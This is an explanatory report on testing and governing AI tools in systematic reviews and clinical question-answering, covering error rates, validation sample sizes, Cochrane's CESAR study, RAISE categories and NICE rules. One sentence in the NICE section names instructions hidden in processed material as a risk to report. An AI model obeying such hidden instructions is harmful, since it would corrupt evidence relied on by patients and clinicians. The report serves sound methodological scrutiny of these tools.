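Grawitch is right that a change of wording isn't proof of exaggeration, as the bariatric surgery example shows. But discussion sections aren't always bolder than abstracts. In the health care journal Thelwall examined, the main claim was strongest in the abstract and weakest in the discussion. Extending a result to new patients requires evidence about those patients, such as their baseline risk and whether the treatment works the same way for them. A summary that extends the result without saying so hides the need for this evidence.

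Limiting a finding to the exact trial population would also be a mistake. Drug X doesn't stop working when a woman turns 66, and a clinician who refused to prescribe it to her because of her age would be misusing the trial. The summary should report the finding for the people studied and keep any wider claim separate. For drug X, it could give the result for women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes, then add that the trial did not include men or people without diabetes. A clinician who prescribes the drug to a 67-year-old woman with diabetes would then know that she is slightly older than the women studied.

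## Testing an AI tool inside a systematic review

A team with thousands of records can't check every AI decision by hand, the way a reader can compare one summary with its source. The team therefore has to measure how often its AI tool makes errors at each stage of the review.

*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 studies that compared LLMs with people doing the same task. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes otto-SR, a system of LLMs that screens papers, extracts data and judges risk of bias. Otto-SR made far fewer errors than was typical in those studies.

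| Stage | Costliest error | Error rate in the 19 studies: median (range) | otto-SR's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Excluding an eligible study | 28% (1–83%) | 3.3% |
| Data extraction | A wrong entry that looks right | 14% (4–31%) | 6.9% |
| Risk of bias | Rating a flawed study as sound | 27% (10–56%) | Reported as agreement, not errors |
| Statistical synthesis | Combining wrong or mismatched data | Not tested | Not tested separately |

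The two columns come from different reviews, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Most of the 19 studies tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Many covered only one review, and some researchers already knew the right answers or adjusted their prompts during the test, which would inflate the model's measured performance. Clark and colleagues concluded that LLMs could assist people with most of these tasks but not replace them. The exception was searching, where early chatbots missed a median of 91% of the relevant studies.

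### Screening

An LLM screener receives the review's eligibility criteria and one record at a time, and marks the record as eligible, ineligible or uncertain. If it wrongly includes a record, someone wastes a few minutes on the full paper, but probably nobody will look again at a study it wrongly excludes. Recall therefore matters more than specificity, the share of ineligible records that the tool rejects.

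Recall varies widely from one review to the next. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a scoping review from October 2026, describes a test on 22,665 records in which recall ranged from 81% to 97%, and another in which GPT-4 found only 42% of the eligible studies. It concludes that results differ more between reviews than between models.

The choice of model still matters. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three LLMs on titles and abstracts from five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 found 77–89%. But Qwen 2.5 saved the most reading, so a team choosing a tool by time saved would have picked the one that missed the most eligible studies.

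A tool's accuracy can also depend on the type of document. In one of the studies that Clark and colleagues collected, GPT-4 screened full texts in three batches of 50: English journal articles, reports published outside journals, and articles in other languages. Its error rate ranged from 4% to 46%. A team that searches beyond English-language journals should therefore test its tool on each type of document.

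### Data extraction

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, tested how well three LLMs extracted data from reports of randomised trials. The extracted data were mostly right, but the models left out a lot of key information. A blank cell in the extraction table at least prompts someone to open the paper, whereas a wrong entry is harder to notice. Lin and Yeh say their system, meta-pipe, can produce wrong entries by taking figures from the wrong table, mistaking a secondary outcome for the main one, or confusing intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all patients in the groups the researchers assigned them to, while a per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the treatment plan.

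A low error rate per field can still affect many studies. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* used Elicit, a commercial research tool, to draft its extraction table, then compared the draft with the reviewers' own reading. The two differed in about 0.9% of the fields, but those fields belonged to 3 of the 15 studies.

An average also gives every cell equal weight. Suppose a tool fills in 13 cells for the drug X cohort study, gets 12 right, but wrongly enters "randomised trial" as the study design. Its accuracy is 92%, about the same as otto-SR's, but anyone who relies on the table will conclude that drug X prevents heart attacks. To prevent causal upgrades and scope inflation, a person should check four fields in every study.

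| Field | What to confirm in the paper | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | Who or what decided which patients got the treatment | Causal upgrade |
| Adjustment for confounders | Which differences the researchers adjusted for, and whether the extracted result is the crude or the adjusted one | Causal upgrade |
| Eligibility criteria | Who could take part and whom the researchers excluded | Scope inflation |
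| Analysed population | Whether the result covers everyone, only those who followed the treatment, or a subgroup | Both |

Software can't yet take over the first of these checks. The makers of Nested Knowledge, a commercial review platform, report their own tests in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review* (2025). The software got the number of participants right 91% of the time, but the type of study only 74%.

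### Risk-of-bias assessment

The tool judges a study's risk of bias by reading the paper's methods and answering set questions, such as whether staff could predict which treatment the next patient would get. If it rates a flawed study as sound, a panel using GRADE may see no reason to lower the certainty of the evidence.

Cao and colleagues compared otto-SR's ratings of 345 studies with reference ratings decided by people. On Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, otto-SR scored 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. But AC2 can be high when most studies deserve the same rating. Suppose 95 of 100 trials have a low risk of bias and 5 have a high one. A tool that rated every trial "low" would miss all five high-risk trials, yet it would score about 0.95 on the simplest version of Gwet's measure, compared with 0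 on Cohen's kappa. A team should therefore ask how many of the high-risk studies a tool identified.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, from August 2026, compared four LLMs with experts on 24 papers about whether a virus like one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three experts read each paper, and the researchers tested whether adding a model's answers to theirs lowered the overall agreement. Adding answers from GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano did not. The two Gemini models were too lenient on one important task, often crediting papers with meeting criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer when the experts did not. A review team that relied on those answers could overstate the evidence that the virus causes cancer.

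Matching the experts was not a very demanding test, because the experts often disagreed with each other. At least two of the three gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but on a yes-or-no question two out of three people always agree. A standard measure that corrects for chance put the experts' agreement at only 0.34. The researchers thought this measure gave too much weight to single disagreements, so they designed their own. They also found that the models remained weak at judging methods and noticing contradictions within a paper, both of which matter when assessing risk of bias. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, likewise concludes that research hasn't shown that general-purpose LLMs can appraise evidence on their own.

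### Statistical synthesis

LLMs can make arithmetic mistakes, so a well-designed system leaves the calculations to statistical software. In meta-pipe, a program called R combines the results, and the draft report takes its figures straight from R's output, so the LLM cannot invent them. The main danger is that the numbers given to R are wrong.

In an invented example, two trials of a blood pressure drug each have 100 patients per group. One finds no difference and the other finds a drop of 4 points. In both, the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary, is 10. The trials are equally precise, so the pooled drop is 2 points. The second paper also gives a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of a group's average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, or 10 ÷ 10 = 1. If the tool enters this 1 as the standard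 deviation, the second trial looks 10 times as precise as the first. A trial's weight is proportional to the square of its precision, so the second trial gets 100 times the weight of the first, and the pooled drop becomes 3.96 points. A person who checks the weights will notice that one of two equally precise trials has 99% of the total.

The tool can also combine results that shouldn't be pooled. If it averaged the crude risk ratio of 0.67 for drug X with adjusted ratios from other cohort studies, the pooled figure would include confounding that the other researchers had tried to remove.

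Researchers have measured this stage much less than the others. Lin and Yeh haven't yet tested meta-pipe's accuracy at any stage. Cao and colleagues recalculated the results of published reviews, but only after people had checked the data.

### How errors build up

Lin and Yeh calculate that if each of ten stages were 95% accurate and errors were independent, only about 60% of the final output would be correct (0.95^10). They consider this far too pessimistic because people correct some errors along the way and the statistical software, R, adds no LLM errors. A wrongly excluded study also can't cause further mistakes in extraction, since no data are extracted from it.

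Another reason not to assume that errors at each stage are independent is that a confusing paper is likely to cause trouble at every stage. Suppose a tool handles 100 papers in three stages and makes errors in 10 of them at each stage. If the errors fall at random, about 73 papers will have no errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the same 10 papers cause all the errors, 90 will have none. In that case, assuming independence would overstate the number of papers affected, giving about 27 instead of 10.

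Assuming that two checks miss errors independently makes the second check look more useful than it is. If each check misses 10% of errors, independence would mean that both miss only 1%. But if a team runs the same model twice, the second run may repeat the first one's mistakes, so the share of errors missed by both could be close to 10%.

One early mistake can also produce several later ones. If a tool labels the drug X cohort study as a randomised trial, it will use the wrong questions to assess risk of bias. The GRADE rating will start at high instead of low, and "reduced" will seem the right verb for the summary. Correcting the label before these steps prevents all three errors.

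### otto-SR's reproduction of 12 Cochrane reviews

The fullest test so far of a whole chain of AI steps was of otto-SR, which Cao and colleagues first compared with graduate-level researchers. In screening 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible records and the researchers found 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the ineligible records. In data extraction, otto-SR was correct on 93.1% of 4,495 data points, compared with about 79.7% for the researchers.

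The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference abstract by Cao, reports that this took two days, compared with about 12 work-years by conventional methods. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and in the typical review it wrongly excluded none. With the new data, two pooled results became statistically significant and one was no longer significant.

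People played a larger part in this than early descriptions suggested. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the otto-SR paper, concluded in the 2025 abstract on the project's page that LLMs can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". The revised abstract omits that claim and says that two people verified the screening and extraction before the team combined the results. The three changed conclusions are therefore evidence for otto-SR with human checking, not for otto-SR alone.

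Lin and Yeh point out that the evaluation also relied on an LLM judge. This matters most for extraction, where the judge has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. It might be more likely to accept the full phrases that LLMs tend to write than a person's shorthand. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* raises a similar concern about several extraction studies that used LLMs to assess their own output. Such a bias could explain some of the 13-point gap between otto-SR and the people, though probably not all of it.

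The recall figure is also limited because the five reviews' own final decisions served as the correct answers. The 96.7% is the share of studies found by the original authors that otto-SR also found. If those authors missed eligible studies, as the later test on 12 reviews suggests authors do, the figure doesn't measure how many of those otto-SR would have caught.

Most teams also cannot try the system on their own reviews. *Otto-SR*, a health librarian's page on UBC Wiki, lists it as unreleased in 2026.

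Any published score is hard to interpret because the prompts may have been refined on the test data. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies containing 440 tests of LLMs on review tasks. In all but one test, the researchers did not report setting the test data aside before they refined their prompts. A prompt adjusted until it works on one set of papers may do worse on another. Christian Cao, the lead author of the otto-SR paper, was also an author of this study.

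### Validation within the review

An AI tool's performance varies so much between reviews that a team needs test results from its own review. The RAISE guidance, which Cochrane supports, makes some uses of AI conditional on such testing. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane explains in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* that no tool has enough evidence for a general roll-out, so teams need to validate a tool in the specific review before they use it.

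For screening, the team could proceed as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of the records. A sample from the top of a ranked list would contain the easiest cases.
2. Have two people screen the sample without seeing the tool's decisions.
3. Use part of the sample to refine the prompt. Then fix the prompt, the model version and any cut-off score.
4. Run the tool on the rest of the sample, and count how many of the eligible studies it finds.

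Suppose the sample in step 4 contains 30 eligible studies and the tool finds them all. Its recall in the test is 100%, but its long-run recall may be lower. If the tool misses a share *p* of eligible studies in the long run, its chance of finding all *n* in a sample is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tool that misses 10% of eligible studies would therefore still find all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9^30).

Statisticians usually rule out miss rates that would give a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, an approximation called the rule of three. The table gives examples.

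| Eligible studies in the sample, all found | Miss rate still possible | Records to screen if 2% are eligible | Records to screen if 0.5% are eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| 60 | 5% | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 15,000 | 60,000 |

These figures apply only if the tool misses nothing. If it misses one of 60 eligible studies, its true miss rate could be nearly 8%, and the team would need 93 eligible studies with only one miss to bring that upper limit back to 5%.

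Testing the tool takes a lot of work. The reviews that Scotti and colleagues examined had an average of 5,772 records, so a team that screened 3,000 by hand would have screened over half of them. If 2% of records were eligible, the other 2,772 would contain about 55 eligible studies, and a tool that missed 5% of these would miss about 3.

Many reviews don't contain enough eligible studies for such a test. The five reviews used to compare Llama, Gemini and Qwen had 20, 24, 32, 46 and 70 eligible studies, so only one could have supplied 60. A team with a small review can still use the tool to put likely records first, or to supplement two human screeners, but can't show that the tool is safe to use alone.

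Testing a tool is easier when updating a review, because the studies already included can serve as the test. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* describes prompts for a living review, which a team updates continually. Using these prompts, the LLM found every study that the review finally included and would have cut screening by about 80%. The rule of three applies to that perfect score too, so the true miss rate may be above zero. Older studies may also be easier for an LLM to recognise if they, or the published review, were in its training data.

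The same arithmetic works for data extraction, as long as the team counts each field separately. To show that serious errors affect no more than 3% of a field's entries, the team needs to check about 100 entries and find no serious errors. A review of 30 studies has only 30 entries for study design, so checking all 30 against the papers makes more sense than estimating an error rate from some of them.

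### Cochrane's platform study

Cochrane is testing AI tools in working reviews through a project called CESAR (Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods). *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of 253 people who work on reviews, guidelines and similar assessments, 89% of whom had used an automation tool. Users often gave up on these tools, and the main barrier was not knowing how well a tool performed.

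Cochrane reports that developers submitted 48 tools and that it chose between them using information the developers supplied. Eighteen passed a first screening for usefulness, maturity and cost, and the nine with the highest scores went to an advisory group. The group removed two that had no public evaluation, ranked the other seven, and picked Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. The other five are in reserve. Cochrane stresses that selection is not an endorsement.

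*Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a study of AI tools in systematic reviews. The design comes from drug trials that test several treatments against one control group, and drop or add treatments as results come in. Review teams will screen titles and abstracts, screen full texts and extract data in the usual way, with two people working independently. The researchers will compare this with the same tasks done partly or wholly by AI, measuring accuracy, time, ease of use and whether a tool gives the same answers when run again. They will also trace how errors affect the reviews' conclusions, which few earlier studies have done.

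Slides by the lead investigator, Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, give the rules for dropping a tool. A screening tool is dropped if its recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For data extraction, the corresponding limits are 90% and 98%, and a tool is also dropped if more than 3% of its entries contain major errors, defined as errors that could lead to a wrong conclusion.

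These rules remove poor tools but don't prove that the remaining ones are good. A tool that found 27 of 30 eligible studies would pass, but its recall of 90% would have a confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. CESAR will cover only 10 to 15 review updates, chosen for convenience, so its estimates for rare errors will be imprecise. Gartlehner works at both Cochrane Austria and RTI International, and the slides disclose that RTI invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He reports no personal ties to either company.

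Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for late 2026, but neither appears to be public as of early December. The closest to an early result is a column in Nature by Cochrane's editor-in-chief, *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, which describes current screening and extraction tools as "far from ready for mainstream adoption". It reports that both the software and its users needed long training, and that the whole process had so far taken longer for each review than manual work. The makers of Nested Knowledge, by contrast, report that their software halves the time for screening abstracts and saves 70–80% on some kinds of extraction. Both accounts could be accurate, since the company's figures are for single tasks and Cochrane's experience is of whole reviews by teams new to the tools.

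## What Cochrane and other evidence bodies require

Cochrane lets review authors use any AI tool, including ones it hasn't tested, as long as they can show that the tool won't weaken the review. Three similar organisations have adopted the same rule: the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The rule is a condition for publishing with the four organisations, not a law.

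Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) set out the rule in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, which appeared in all four organisations' journals. It covers every kind of automation, from simple rule-based software to LLMs.

### The joint position statement

Authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the findings. They must justify that decision by showing that the tool is methodologically sound and suits their review. Flemyng and colleagues describe the decision as a trade-off. Authors should consider who will use the review, how much error those readers can tolerate, and what could reduce the risk.

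AI can sometimes improve a review. In rapid reviews, which shorten the usual methods to save time, often only one person screens the abstracts. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a lone screener has a 13% risk of excluding a relevant study, and suggest that AI could reduce this risk by acting as a second screener.

The statement also calls for human oversight, but a person doesn't necessarily have to check every output. Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* explains that authors meet this requirement by taking responsibility, justifying the tool and reporting its use. A team could therefore let a tool exclude studies by itself, provided the team had tested it properly and could defend the decision.

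Finally, authors should disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements. This includes AI that helps to:

- decide which studies are eligible
- extract data or assess risk of bias
- combine results or rate the certainty of evidence
- draft text on the strength of the evidence or what it implies for practice
- write a plain-language summary

Authors generally don't have to disclose AI used only to improve a manuscript's spelling, grammar or structure, although some journals may have stricter rules.

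### What authors must report

For each tool that they disclose, authors should report:

1. its name, its version and the dates they used it
2. what they used it for, which parts of the review it affected, and any changes to its standard settings
3. why its use was justified, including published tests, any tests within the review, and how they checked the output
4. their own financial and other interests in the tool, and who funded it
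5. its limitations and possible biases, and how each might have affected the review

They should also publish their prompts, the tool's outputs, and any data and code where practical.

Cochrane reviews of treatments and other interventions submitted since 5 January 2026 must have a section headed "Disclosure of artificial intelligence use", according to Cochrane's *Author Digest, March 2026*. Other types of review have needed one since 4 May.

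Cochrane also extended its conflict-of-interest policy in 2026. Authors must now declare any interest in an AI tool they used for the review or the manuscript, and since 4 May they have had to do so on a new form. But Cochrane treats an interest as a potential conflict only if it is directly relevant to the subject of the review. An author who owned shares in a screening tool would have to declare them in a review of drug X, but they probably wouldn't count as a conflict. Readers should still note the shares, because that author would have a reason to report that the tool worked well.

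Many journals also ask authors to follow PRISMA, the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews. The 2020 version calls for details of any automation tools used to select studies, collect data or assess risk of bias, and its flow diagram has a space for the number of records those tools excluded. *ARISMA* (2026), a proposal for a new standard, argues that PRISMA and related checklists give incomplete guidance on when AI is appropriate, how to validate it and which decisions people must make. It offers its own checklist and a scheme for validating tools.

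### The protocol template, filled in

Before the review begins, authors should decide how they will use AI and describe this in the protocol. The joint statement includes a template for this, and Flemyng gives a newer version that adds a line on human oversight. In the following invented example, a team is reviewing whether drug X prevents heart attacks in people with type 2 diabetes, and expects to find mostly cohort studies.

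> We will use Tool Y (version 3.2, January 2027), developed by Company Y, to draft our data extraction table. We will follow its user guide, but add a prompt asking for a quotation from the full paper to support each entry on study design, adjustment for confounders, eligibility criteria and analysed population. We consider the outputs suitable for this review because an independent evaluation found errors in 3% of the tool's entries from 60 reports of diabetes trials, and because we will test the tool ourselves and check its entries. The evaluation included no cohort studies, so we will first try the tool on 10 of them, and two authors will extract the same data without seeing its output. If the tool gets the study design wrong in any of the 10, we will extract that field ourselves. One author will check every entry against the paper, a second will recheck the four fields that require quotations,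 and either can overrule the tool. The tool may enter a crude result instead of an adjusted one, or miss exclusions that appear only in supplementary tables, and either error could change our conclusions. We will publish the prompts, the outputs and our corrections as supplementary material.

The test on 10 studies would reveal a very poor tool but couldn't show that a tool is safe to use unchecked. A tool that got the design wrong in a quarter of studies would still get all 10 right about 6% of the time (0.75^10). The protocol's main safeguard is checking every entry. The template doesn't require the supporting quotations or the second check of four fields, which the invented team added to guard against causal upgrade and scope inflation.

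### RAISE and its five categories

The joint statement supports the aims of RAISE, which gives more detailed advice in three papers. According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, the RAISE group published a single paper in September 2024, expanded it to three in 2025 and has updated them since. RAISE 1 lists the duties of each party involved, including authors, research organisations and software developers. RAISE 2 covers how to build and evaluate tools, and RAISE 3 covers how to choose and use them.

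RAISE 3 includes questions to ask about a tool before using it, covering its purpose, training and test data, performance, ease of use, and documentation and terms of use. Authors then decide whether to use the tool as it is, use it with extra precautions, or reject it. Tool Y would need extra precautions because the independent evaluation covered only trials, while the review mostly covers cohort studies. Relying on that evaluation alone would be much like scope inflation, since it would apply a finding about one kind of paper to another.

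The 2026 version of RAISE 3 also sorts uses of AI into five categories. The definitions below come from Cochrane, and the disclosure rules come from Flemyng.

| Category | How authors may use the output | What they disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Directly, allowing for known limitations | The use, with a brief justification |
| Human verification required | After a person has read it, usually in full, and corrected it | How they checked it, and the justification |
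| Requires validation within the review | If tests in that review show that the tool performs well enough, for example as well as people do | Full details, including the tests |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | As a starting point that people rework extensively, or in addition to the usual methods | Full details, including any tests |
| Not acceptable for use | Not at all | – |

The category depends on both the task and the kind of tool. For example, RAISE gives an "acceptable" rating to simple software that counts keywords to help plan a search. The next table covers LLMs and tools built on them. It combines extracts published by Cochrane, Flemyng and Lenkewitz's list in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, and, where marked, the software company Nested Knowledge's summary, *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*.

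| Review task | Category |
|---|---|
| Suggesting questions and drafting the protocol | Human verification required |
| Exploring the literature before the formal search | Acceptable for use |
| Translating search queries | Human verification required |
| Finding studies for the review itself | Exploratory and supplementary use (company's summary) |
| Screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment | Requires validation within the review |
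| Drafting text | Human verification required |
| Combining numerical results across studies | Not acceptable for use (company's summary) |

Flemyng is more cautious about LLMs than the "acceptable" rating for early exploration suggests, advising authors to either check the output of every LLM-based tool or validate the tool within the review.

Nested Knowledge also reports that RAISE warns about software that ranks records by likely relevance. The usual rules for when to stop reading the ranked list are "largely overconfident and fail to prevent missing relevant records", so a team that stops after a set number of irrelevant records in a row could miss eligible studies.

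### Why summarising is not synthesis

The strictest entry in the table, on combining results, comes from Nested Knowledge, a company that stands to gain from it. The company uses ordinary statistical software for this task and classes its own product as acceptable. It also warns that its summary is incomplete and that it has no connection with RAISE. But Thomas and Hair take a similar position in their slides, one of which reads "Summarisation is not synthesis", and Thomas co-wrote RAISE.

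Nested Knowledge distinguishes synthesising studies from summarising them. To synthesise studies, researchers have to decide whether it makes sense to combine them, then test whether the result holds up under different assumptions. An LLM that summarises several papers does neither. If only some papers on drug X adjusted for kidney disease, an LLM could write that "studies consistently show a benefit" even though the studies had measured different things. An LLM may still write the code for a statistical analysis, as long as a reviewer knows enough to check it.

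The company is less clear about written summaries of several studies. It reports that RAISE advises against using AI for them, but elsewhere classes them as exploratory. It lists rewriting a human-written synthesis in plain language among the more suitable uses of AI. Under the joint statement, authors would have to disclose that use too.

### Which rules could catch the two errors

Neither the joint statement nor the definitions of the five categories mention causal upgrade or scope inflation, by name or in equivalent terms. The joint statement warns of biased algorithms, opaque decisions and fabricated output, but a summary can turn an association into a cause without any of these. Authors could still catch both errors by applying several of the general rules with these errors in mind.

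Validating a tool within the review could show that it confuses cohort studies with trials or leaves out eligibility criteria, but an overall accuracy figure could hide these errors. Thomas and Hair note that a tool will probably extract some items better than others, and that people often have to judge how serious each error is. The team should therefore report validation results separately for study design and patient population.

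Human verification could catch an error in the wording only if the checker goes back to the source. The category's definition requires a person to read the output and correct it as needed, but doesn't specify what to compare it with. Someone who read only "Drug X cuts heart attacks by a third" would find nothing to correct. For any sentence about a treatment's effect, the checker should also have the paper's methods section and its description of the patients.

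The exemption for language editing is the largest gap. If an LLM changes "was associated with fewer" to "reduced" while polishing a paragraph, the author could reasonably consider this a grammar edit and not disclose it, so an editor would have no reason to look for the change. Help with writing was also by far the most common use in the AI disclosures that Bastounis and colleagues examined. Authors can close the gap by comparing the text before and after editing and checking every change to a verb, a qualifier or a description of the patients.

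None of these bodies sets a maximum error rate either. Flemyng writes that there is no agreement on what counts as "good enough", and advises authors to choose their own threshold before they test a tool. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) describes a survey that asked people in the field how accurate AI-assisted reviews should be. Cochrane used the responses to help set the limits at which it will drop a tool from its platform study.

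Those limits apply only to that study, and some have varied. For data extraction, the minimum recall is 92% in Flemyng and 90% in the lead investigator's slides, and the target is 97% in Flemyng and 98% in the slides. Both set a limit of 3% for entries with major errors. On its own, that limit would allow 24 major errors in a table with 40 studies and 20 fields. If all 24 were in the study design field, the table would list the wrong design for more than half the studies.

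### What developers should publish

Review authors can't judge a tool if its developer keeps the test results private. Flemyng and colleagues therefore call on developers to publish each tool's terms of use, an explanation of how it works, full reports of its training and testing, and its strengths, limitations and possible biases. For example, a tool tested only on papers in English may do worse in a review that includes papers in other languages.

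RAISE 2 also covers the need to keep the data used to refine an LLM's prompts separate from the data used to test it. Flemyng and Lenkewitz illustrate the general point with two medical students. One scored 95% in an exam after seeing a leaked copy of the paper, and the other scored 68% without seeing it. The lower score is the better guide to what a student knows. Nearly all the published tests of LLMs that Lai and colleagues examined may have produced inflated scores for the same reason.

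Flemyng lists reasons to reject a tool, including:

- no published test in a relevant setting
- claims about performance that rest only on the developer's own studies
- no way to monitor or audit its output
- terms that let the company train its models on users' material, with no way to opt out
- a developer who doesn't answer questions

The evidence bodies can't force a company to publish anything, but authors can refuse to use its product. Flemyng reports that some developers did publish missing information after Cochrane contacted them.

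### NICE's rules for submitted evidence

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) produces guidance for the health service in England. When NICE evaluates a drug, the manufacturer submits evidence on how well it works and what it costs, and an independent group assesses that evidence. NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) sets rules for AI use by both the manufacturer and the independent group.

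Organisations that submit evidence to NICE should use AI only where it has demonstrable value. If a more familiar and explainable method might work, they should present its results first. They should discuss their plans with NICE, declare any use of AI, explain why they chose it, and report what people contributed. They should also report the risks they found, such as instructions to the AI hidden in the material it processes, and how they dealt with them. They remain accountable for all the evidence they submit.

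NICE's statement comes closest to addressing causal upgrade in a paragraph on using AI to estimate how well one treatment works compared with another. NICE calls this a higher-risk use of AI because the estimates can be so influential. It says that those who use AI this way should test whether the result changes under different assumptions, check it against other methods, and compare it with existing clinical evidence.

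This rule covers the analysis but not the wording of the result. Suppose the manufacturer of drug X used machine learning to adjust a cohort study for frailty. The rule would apply, and the extra checks might reveal that the records had missed half of the frail women. If the manufacturer instead had an LLM summarise the published study, and the LLM wrote that the drug "cuts heart attacks", only the general duties would apply. NICE mentions summarising clinical evidence and predicting how well a treatment would work in a different population as possible uses of AI, but endorses neither. It sets no specific test for AI summaries of clinical evidence.

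The statement dates from August 2024, and NICE lists no later review of it. Sonabend-Friend (2026), in *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, still presented it as current guidance in February 2026. NICE plans to add principles for generative AI from its own research. The 2024 statement holds that AI should add to human involvement and not replace it, but Sonabend-Friend's slides on the future include AI systems trusted to carry out a whole literature review without human intervention. Future versions of the statement may need to resolve this difference.

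### Whether authors can meet these duties

An obvious criticism of these rules is that they make authors responsible for testing products they didn't build and may not understand. Flemyng and colleagues concede that testing a tool within a review takes time, effort and skill, and that authors will have to decide whether the benefit is worth it. Cochrane's own experience supports the criticism, since it says it had the capacity to evaluate only two tools in its platform study. A team of clinicians writing one review in their spare time has far less capacity.

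*Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, a position statement from a Cochrane methods group, warns that the need for speed makes AI especially appealing and potentially risky. It repeats RAISE's advice not to rely on tools without robust validation.

The evidence bodies have responded mainly with help for authors. Cochrane has produced a shorter version of RAISE 3's questions and is preparing more training for authors and editors. The platform study should also provide independent results that others can use. Under the joint statement, authors may be able to justify a tool by citing its properly justified use in a similar review.

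The training and the shared results should help, but the shortcut is risky because two reviews on similar topics may still differ in their eligibility criteria or in how clearly the papers describe their methods. Many reviews also contain too few eligible studies for a convincing test, which training can't fix. The team behind such a review can still use an LLM to draft its extraction table, but someone will have to check every entry against the papers, which takes much of the time the tool was meant to save.

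## Judging tools that answer clinicians' questions

A review team can check an AI tool's entries against the papers before anyone relies on them, but a clinician with a patient waiting rarely can. Much of the checking therefore has to happen when a hospital decides which tool its staff may use. Two comparisons from mid-2026 reached opposite conclusions about which tools are better, and neither measured causal upgrade or scope inflation.

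### How the products work

OpenEvidence answers a question within seconds, according to datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*. It uses retrieval-augmented generation over medical papers and guidelines, some of which it licenses from publishers such as the JAMA Network. Advertising funds the tool, which is free for verified US clinicians. The company has withdrawn it from Europe. UpToDate Expert AI works similarly but draws on UpToDate, a reference work written by clinicians. An individual subscription cost about $699 a year in February 2026.

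*OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of an October study in JAMA, reports that more than 950,000 US clinicians asked OpenEvidence 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the questions were about treatment, where presenting a correlation as a cause or applying a finding too broadly can do the most harm, and 14% were about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35–88% of questions fell outside the physician's field, which makes a wrong answer harder to spot. Three of the JAMA study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

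Outside researchers can't see the instructions that the makers give the model, or how the search component chooses and ranks passages. They often can't tell which version they are testing, because OpenEvidence gives no version numbers. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company released three new models in September 2026. Every test described below therefore used an older product.

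### Two comparisons with opposite results

Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, published the first comparison in Nature Medicine on 12 June 2026. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against the general-purpose models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. One test used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which follows the style of the US medical licensing exam. Another used 500 HealthBench prompts, for which graders score free-text answers against a list of criteria. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the results.

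| | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best general model | 97.4% (Gemini) | 88.0% (GPT) |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

These two tests are the weaker part of the study. OpenAI created HealthBench, and the graders were the same three general models being compared. The journal's *Peer Review File* also shows that the researchers queried the general models in February 2026 but had collected the clinical tools' answers the previous autumn.

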